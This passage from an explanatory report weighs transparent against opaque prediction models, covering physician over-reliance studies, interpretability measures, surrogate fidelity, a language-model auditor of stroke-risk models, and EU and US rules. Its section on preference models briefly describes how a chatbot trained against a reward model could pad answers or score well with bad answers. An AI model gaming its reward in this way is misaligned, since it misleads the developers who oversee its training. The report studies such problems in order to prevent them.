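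This conflicts with the apartment experiments, in which a visible formula did not make people follow good advice more closely. Differences between the tasks could explain the conflict. A radiologist can compare an explanation with a scan and years of training, whereas someone estimating an apartment price may know little beyond the features on the screen. People in the apartment experiments also earned a flat $1 to $2.50, regardless of how accurate their estimates were. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that results may differ for medicine, for expert users, and for decision trees or rule lists.

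However, expertise does not prevent over-reliance. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024), 32 physicians chose treatments for twelve invented myeloma patients, using results from a simulated clinical trial and a model's predictions. When the two disagreed, most physicians moved towards the treatment the model's predictions supported, often before reading how the model had been validated. Afterwards, few could describe the validation.

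*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a similar problem with advice from a language model. The researchers did not tell the 46 physicians that some of the answers or citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on some of the wrong advice.

A wrong prediction could be harder to reject with a plausible explanation than with none. Clinicians in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) found that explanations of single predictions increased their trust, particularly when the features matched their own knowledge. They also found the plots confusing and slow to use in fast-paced care.

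### Why a count of splits is a weak measure

A count of splits, rules or features treats every addition to a model as equally hard to read. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They wrote sets of rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on outside knowledge. Participants worked out the rules' output for a case, checked a proposed output, or judged whether a change to the case would alter the answer. These are the estimated extra seconds per correctly answered question:

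| Change to the rules | Treatment | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each line's output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Concepts defined separately, not written out where they apply | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more repeat of each condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

A new concept added as much time as five or six extra lines. Length had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two settings, and repetition had no statistically significant effect in either. Readers were also faster when a condition was written out in full wherever it applied. If the dental clinic defined a "risky booking" as a past absence plus a long wait and then used the term in three rules, its receptionists might take longer than if each rule stated both conditions. But Lage and colleagues cite earlier work in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes sped readers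 up, and other work in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. That may be because participants were told to put accuracy before speed, and because only 367 of the 900 people recruited remained in the analysis. Most of the others had failed the practice questions, so the results apply to people who could already use such rules.

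Small models can also be hard to use for reasons unrelated to length. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, found that 36 skilled participants could not reliably reproduce the outputs of small logistic regressions from their weights. Few people can convert log-odds to probabilities in their heads. The researchers replaced the conversion with a straight line:

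```
chance ≈ 0.5 + total/5.2,   limited to between 0 and 1
```

Participants did much better with this version. In the clinic's additive model, one past absence would add 19 percentage points. The approximation can change decisions near a threshold, though. A patient with a total of −1.5 has an 18 per cent chance of missing an appointment under the original formula and 21 per cent under the straight line, so the clinic would now phone that patient. To keep the same decisions, it would have to raise its threshold from 20 to about 23 per cent.

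The apartment experiments support preferring small models when people need to predict the output, since people found this easier with two visible features than with eight. They provide no evidence that a smaller model's mistakes are easier to catch. None of these experiments varied the number of splits in a decision tree, so the evidence about splits is indirect. Counting splits is an easy way to compare candidate trees, but it cannot show whether receptionists or doctors will understand the chosen one.

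### A protocol for testing human use

A hospital can combine the better features of these designs into a test of its own model:

1. Recruit the people who will use the model, and collect past cases with known outcomes that played no part in fitting it.
2. Assign the readers at random to three groups. All three see the cases. One group has no model, one also sees the model's predictions, and one sees the same predictions and the full model.
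3. Give instructions and check that the readers understood them. Then let them practise on cases with the correct answers, as in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), where participants also wrote down their strategy before the test.
4. Have the readers decide on a mixture of ordinary cases and cases with planted errors, and record the time for each.
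5. Afterwards, have the readers who saw a model work out its predictions for new cases. Doing this earlier could anchor their decisions.

| Question | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Can readers predict the model's output? | Their guesses with the model's actual predictions |
| Do they notice its errors? | The share of planted errors they correct, and the share of correct predictions they wrongly overrule |
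| Do they decide better? | Sensitivity and specificity in each group |
| Is it quick enough? | Median time per case in each group |

The group that sees only predictions represents users of an opaque model, because the formula is hidden but the accuracy is the same. If the hospital is choosing between its transparent model and an actual neural network, it needs a fourth group that uses the network. The group without a model is just as important. In *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine* (2026), nine clinicians predicted which patients would need a breathing tube again. Their accuracy rose from 59.5 to 73.2 per cent when they received predictions with explanations. The reported comparison doesn't include a group that received predictions alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. Time per batch also fell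 from 206 to 53 minutes, but clinicians who had first worked alone were revising earlier answers, so part of the reduction may come from familiarity with the cases.

Planted errors should resemble the faults that transparent models really have. The hospital could include a patient with an unusual combination of features, a missing value recorded as "no", and a case that depends on a misleading term such as the one for asthma. It should tell readers about the errors only afterwards, so that they don't apply false lessons at work. It should also count the correct predictions that readers overrule, because a reader who distrusts everything would catch every planted error.

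Whether readers should record their own judgement before seeing the model depends on how the hospital will use the model. Recording a judgement first may help people catch errors, as the third apartment experiment suggests, so a test that includes this step is weak evidence about a ward that skips it. The step also has to come before any contact with the model. In a pilot, people who had seen the two-feature formula gave first estimates close to the model's price before they saw that price, apparently because they had learned how it priced bathrooms and floor area. For the same reason, a reader who has used the model cannot later join the comparison group that works without one.

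The test needs more readers than many clinical studies have had. Suppose readers who see only predictions correct 50 per cent of the planted errors and readers who see the full model correct 35 per cent. Detecting that difference 80 per cent of the time takes about 170 answers per group. If each reader sees four planted errors, each group needs at least 43 readers, and more in practice because one person's answers tend to be alike. A study with nine or twelve clinicians would probably miss the difference.

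If the hospital plans to add a language model's summary, one more group should see the summary beside the full model. The summary should contain some of the planted errors, such as a sentence that describes a falling curve as rising, to test whether readers check the text against the curve. A high simulatability score from another language model cannot replace this test, because it does not measure what doctors notice or how long they take.

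## Deciding whether a transparent model can replace an opaque one

Suppose a hospital has a transparent model that its doctors can use and an opaque model that predicts somewhat better. It can replace the opaque model, keep it and describe it with a surrogate, or keep it and have it audited. The choice depends partly on measurements and partly on what makes a prediction safe to act on: that people can read the model, or that they have tested it thoroughly.

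### The argument for replacing opaque models

Rudin's main argument for using transparent models in high-stakes decisions is that explanations of opaque models are unreliable. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, a doctor can't tell whether her patient is among the other 10 per cent. Rudin concludes that the doctor can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

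The second half of that conclusion is too strong, because an analyst can measure an opaque model's accuracy on real outcomes without explaining its predictions. But the argument does show that a plausible explanation is poor evidence that a particular prediction is right.

Rudin's practical arguments are stronger. COMPAS, the secret score that American courts use, ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Judges have to account for the charge themselves, and she suspects that many don't know this. With a published points score, they would see that the charge is missing. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. But reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

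Another of her arguments is about the number of inputs rather than transparency. COMPAS can require more than 130 facts about a person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A short rule list would avoid most of these errors, but so would an opaque model with five inputs.

Reading a transparent model can also give a misleading reason for a decision. *No silver bullet* argues that reasons taken by hand from a tree or rule list can include many features that made no difference. Suppose the dental clinic uses its rule list and phones a patient who has never missed an appointment and has a wait of 70 days. A receptionist explaining the call from the list would mention both facts, but past attendance made no difference because the clinic phones everybody who waits more than 60 days. For a tree or rule list, a program can quickly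 find a correct reason from which no feature can be dropped, so this problem is a reason to add such a program, not to use an opaque model.

Rudin and colleagues think transparency is probably unnecessary for low-stakes decisions, such as advertising, and where a person can check the result afterwards, as when software outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan. For tabular data, they suggest that many different models often have nearly the best accuracy, so one of them is likely to be readable. A hospital can test this on its own data by comparing the accuracy of its best readable model with that of its best opaque one.

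### The argument for accuracy first

Others hold that demonstrated accuracy matters more than explanation. Medicine already works this way to some extent. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anybody knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. On this view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is readable harms the patients whom the more accurate one would have helped. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* adds that many real problems cannot be modelled adequately in a transparent form, and reports the argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average.

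Defenders of this position also read the asthma example differently. The pneumonia model correctly predicted that patients with asthma would die less often under the care hospitals gave them. It could have helped hospitals find patients likely to die despite that care, but it could not show who was safe to send home. Reading the model exposes the odd asthma term, but asking beforehand whether the data can answer the hospital's question might also reveal the problem. A readable term can even do harm if doctors mistake it for a cause.

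Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that hospitals can both test a model and understand it. Doctors may prescribe a drug without knowing its mechanism, but only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because users need to recognise and control its failures. Understanding a model can also help developers discard a clinically implausible one before they spend years testing it on patients.

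*Stop comparing spells* presents a harder case. One model predicts cardiac arrest in intensive care from five familiar measurements and catches 75 per cent of arrests. Another uses hundreds of variables in combinations that nobody can fully interpret, and catches 85 per cent. The paper first replies that such gaps often arise because developers put too little work into the readable model. That is a good reason to work more on the readable model, but it doesn't help a hospital that has already done so.

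The hospital should first check how often each model raises a false alarm, since a model can catch more arrests simply by sounding more alarms. It also needs to know how staff respond to the alarms. In the radiology experiment described earlier, doctors followed correct advice 82.1 per cent of the time when it came with an explanation and 72.4 per cent of the time when it didn't. If intensive care staff behaved the same way, they would act on 0.75 × 82.1 = 61.6 per cent of arrests with the readable model and 0.85 × 72.4 = 61.5 per cent with the opaque one, so the opaque model's advantage would disappear. But that experiment tested explanations of an opaque model on a different task, and in the apartment-price experiments a visible formula did not make people follow a model more closely. Only a trial with the hospital's own staff could show how they would respond to each model.

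### The argument for validation over explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, agree with Rudin that post-hoc explanations are unreliable for individual patients, but they would rely on thorough validation, both on the developers' own data and on patients from elsewhere. They warn against making explanations a condition for using a model, though they still see a use for explanations of a model's general behaviour. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using these to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

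The objection to individual explanations is strongest for images. If a program highlights the region around a kidney, nobody can tell whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. Cinà and colleagues point out that a feature in a health record, such as a glucose level, has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it makes sense as a reason for the model's prediction.

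Marconi and Cabitza (2025) found that studies of medical AI rarely include external validation or measures of uncertainty. A good result at one hospital may not hold at another, or at the same hospital after its patients or record-keeping change, so each site needs its own tests. For rare outcomes this may be impossible. A hospital that treats five children a year with serious abdominal injuries would need twelve years to collect 60 cases, and as the PECARN example showed, even a perfect score on 60 can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 5 per cent. Its doctors can at least check whether each line of a transparent rule makes sense for the children they see.

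Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity is a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works in other settings, or harder for clinicians to make good decisions with it. He considers transparent models more promising than either post-hoc explanation or reliability alone. External validation can test the first concern, and experiments with doctors can test the second.

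### Three options and their tests

| Option | What makes the prediction | What needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the opaque model | The transparent model | Its errors on real outcomes, at the threshold for action |
| Keep it and add a surrogate | The opaque model | The same, plus the surrogate's fidelity on the cases that matter |
| Keep it and audit it | The opaque model | The same, plus the share of planted faults the auditor finds and its false alarms |

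A surrogate or an audit does not excuse the hospital from validating the model itself.

### Fidelity on the cases that matter

Average fidelity can hide the errors that a hospital cares about most. In the earlier scan example, 20 of 1,000 patients had an injury and the opaque model flagged 19 of them. A surrogate that cleared those 19 patients but matched the model on everyone else would agree with it on 98.1 per cent of patients, yet miss all 20 injuries.

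A surrogate can match a risk score closely on average yet miss a flaw that greatly changes some patients' predictions. In one of the flawed models that Liu and Yang built to test an auditor, unconsciousness lowered a stroke patient's predicted risk instead of raising it. This changed the predictions of only about 1 per cent of patients, but by an average of 3.85 on the log-odds scale, enough to turn a risk of 87 per cent into one of 13 per cent. A surrogate that missed this flaw but was otherwise exact would differ from the model by only about 0.04 on the same scale, averaged over all patients.

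An analyst should measure how often the surrogate and the opaque model agree at the threshold that triggers an action, separately for patients who had the outcome, patients near the threshold, and each important subgroup. The analyst should also examine the largest disagreements individually. The surrogate's length should be reported too, because longer surrogates are usually more faithful but harder to read.

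Software can run both models on every new patient and withhold the surrogate's reasons whenever the outputs differ. This removes Rudin's worry about not knowing which 10 per cent of explanations are wrong, except when the surrogate reaches the same output from different features, as may have happened in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS.

### A language model as auditor

In a study from November 2026, Liu and Yang tested whether a language model can audit a prediction model that it cannot see inside. They used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. On the earlier patients, they trained a logistic regression, an EBM, a set of boosted trees and a neural network. They fitted each type twice, once to predict death within six months and once to predict death or dependency.

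They then made three flawed copies of each model by adding an error to its output:

- A subgroup with 6 to 13 per cent of the patients got a predicted risk that was too low by 1 on the log-odds scale.
- An established risk factor, such as age or drowsiness, had its effect reversed.
- The risk jumped or dropped by 1 at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each, in separate sessions. It could make up patients, submit them to a tool and receive the audited model's log-odds, but it had no access to that model's weights or files, or to the internet. The instructions asked for problems of these three kinds but did not mention planted flaws. Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules before the first run, and a program applied them.

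| Measure | Language model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of its surrogate (R²) | 0.976 | 0.959, analyst's surrogate |
| Terms in the surrogate | 128 (median) | 42, analyst's surrogate |
| Planted flaws found | 69 of 72 runs (96%) | 24 of 24 models, purpose-written script |
| Unexpected relationships that held in later patients | 68 of 601 (11%) | 28 of 101 (28%), regression scan |
| The same, after a check on the training data | 34 of 103 (33%) | 25 of 82 (30%), regression scan |

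The language model's surrogate was a little more faithful than the analyst's but, at 128 terms, three times as long. It differed from the audited model by an average of 0.126 on the log-odds scale, against 0.186 for the analyst's. For a patient whose risk is 50 per cent, those differences are about 3 and 5 percentage points. Few doctors would read 128 terms to reduce the error by two points, and Liu and Yang describe such a surrogate as something to test rather than take in at a glance. For the neural networks, the average difference rose to 0.269.

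The detection rate is impressive, but the three runs on each model always agreed, so the evidence amounts to 23 flaws found out of 24, with a 95 per cent interval of 80 to 99 per cent. The language model missed the smallest of the reversed effects. The script found every flaw, but its writers knew which three kinds to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors, which the language model had to supply from its own knowledge. The study does not show how well either would detect other kinds of flaw.

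False alarms are the main drawback. On flawed models the language model listed about ten problems per run, and in 68 of the 69 successful runs it put the planted flaw first. But it reported problems in most runs on models with no planted flaw, and the first item on the list passed the researchers' check in only six of those 24 runs. Most of the reports that failed the check described real steps or local effects that were too small to count. About 15 per cent of the reports that could be checked described something the researchers could not find in the model. Before a person reads the list, a program can check the reports by querying the model, without using data on patient outcomes.

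The audit was much less useful as a source of medical knowledge. A regression scan tries many possible relationships and lists those with the strongest statistical support. A higher share of the scan's candidates than of the language model's held in later patients, partly because the scan's list was shorter. Once Liu and Yang kept only the relationships that also held in the training data, the two sources did about equally well, and nearly all the language model's remaining relationships were also on the scan's list.

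Auditing by query weakens the argument that people need a readable model to discover faults. The asthma fault in the pneumonia model is the kind of reversed effect that the language model found in 21 of 24 runs. People can sometimes repair such a fault without a readable model too. Liu and Yang planted each flaw by adding an adjustment to the model's output, and a hospital could remove a known fault in the same way. But it would still have to decide how large the adjustment should be, and, as with edits to an EBM's curves, it could not check that decision against the data that produced the fault.

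The auditor should be able to choose its own queries. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o had to work out hidden programs, formal languages and equations. When it only saw examples, its descriptions stopped improving after about ten, but they kept improving when it could choose queries to test its guesses. Showing it the results of queries from another run helped less, so a log of past predictions is probably a poor substitute for live access. Models newer than GPT-4o may make better use of examples.

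In Liu and Yang's data, the eight original models had AUCs between 0.789 and 0.794, and the logistic regressions were as accurate as any of the others. The opaque models offered no gain that could justify the work of auditing them, so a hospital could avoid that work by using a logistic regression.

### Decisions about AI systems

Companies that run AI systems make many yes/no decisions about text, such as whether a post breaks the rules or whether a user is trying to misuse a chatbot. The accuracy gap between transparent and opaque models is usually wider on text than on tables. The rules that Kumar and colleagues had a language model write did well on two spam datasets, but only in comparison with other readable models. RuleChef's test on court judgments, a related screening task, gives a better idea of the gap. Its rules found 72 per cent of personal details, while a neural network found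 92 per cent. At those rates, a rule-based filter would miss 28 of every 100 violations, compared with 8 for a neural network.

What happens after a message is flagged affects how much the gap between a transparent and an opaque classifier matters. If 100 of a million messages break the rules and a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, it raises about 1,000 false alarms and at most 100 true ones, so people have to review the flagged messages. Under the exception that Rudin and colleagues allow, it then matters less that the classifier is readable, and the company can choose the one that misses the fewest violations. But if the company closes an account without review, the user needs a reason they can dispute.

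Readable rules are also easier to evade, because users who know which phrases a filter looks for can avoid them. A company can keep its rules secret, but then the filter is opaque to outsiders, as COMPAS is to a defendant. Investigators who only want to sort records after the event don't have this problem. For example, Kumar and colleagues note that METR's researchers used simple text patterns to sort agents' messages in August 2026.

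Developers face a similar choice when they model human preferences. They often train a neural network to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then train a chatbot to score well on it. An additive model whose features are questions about the answer could do the same job with weights that developers can read. If it gave a positive weight to "Is the answer long?", developers would see before training the chatbot that it would learn to pad its answers. The two models can be compared by how often each picks the answer that people preferred in pairs it has not seen. A small gap on those pairs would not be enough to justify replacing the neural network, though, because the chatbot will produce new kinds of answer as it is trained to score highly, and a short list of features leaves many ways for a bad answer to score well.

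A transparent model can replace a language model on a narrow task, such as sorting a bank's customer questions into five topics, but no readable model can replace a general language model. The transparent models in this field predict one outcome from a limited set of meaningful facts. A language model accepts and produces any text, and its usefulness depends on far more facts and patterns than a short formula could hold. Reading 10 billion of its parameters at one per second would take more than 300 years, and the individual numbers would mean nothing to the reader. For images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word is of little use on its own, Rudin and colleagues propose neural networks with understandable intermediate steps rather than small trees.

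### What the law requires in late 2026

Rudin expects companies to resist transparent models, because a firm that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if its model were a rule that anybody could copy. She thinks only policy can overcome this resistance. Current law in the European Union and the United States encourages transparency but does not require transparent models.

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them and the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy and limitations. Some people affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of its main elements and the system's role in it. An opaque model with good documentation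 may meet all these requirements. The Act's separate transparency rules require disclosure, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

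In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, support health professionals rather than patients, and let those professionals independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published final guidance on these conditions in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. In the guidance, the FDA asks developers to describe the software's logic, data and validation in plain language.

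A points score easily meets the review condition, whereas the developers of a neural network would have to show how a doctor could review its reasoning. Software that fails the conditions is still legal, but it has to meet the FDA's requirements for medical devices. Even software that only applies a seven-line rule might not qualify if it is for emergency departments, because the FDA took the view in 2022 that doctors making time-critical decisions don't have time to review the basis of a recommendation.

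### A decision procedure

1. Write down the decision, the threshold for acting, and the cost of each kind of error.
2. Fit and tune several transparent models and a strong, recent opaque one. Convert the gap into missed cases and false alarms per 1,000 decisions.
3. If the gap is within the noise, or the extra errors are cheap, use a transparent model.
4. If the gap is large, look for better features and errors in the data, then measure it again.
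5. If it is still large, consider the opaque model only if there are enough local cases to validate it and to repeat the validation as patients and practices change. If there are too few, use the transparent model where its errors are tolerable, and otherwise leave the decision to people without a model.
6. Test the remaining candidates with the people who will use them, including a group that works without any model.
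7. If the opaque model wins, audit it before use and after every update, with planted faults and clean copies. Show users a surrogate only where its outputs match the model's, and tell them that it may use different features.
8. Check which legal duties apply to the finished system, since they may depend on who uses it and how quickly they have to act.
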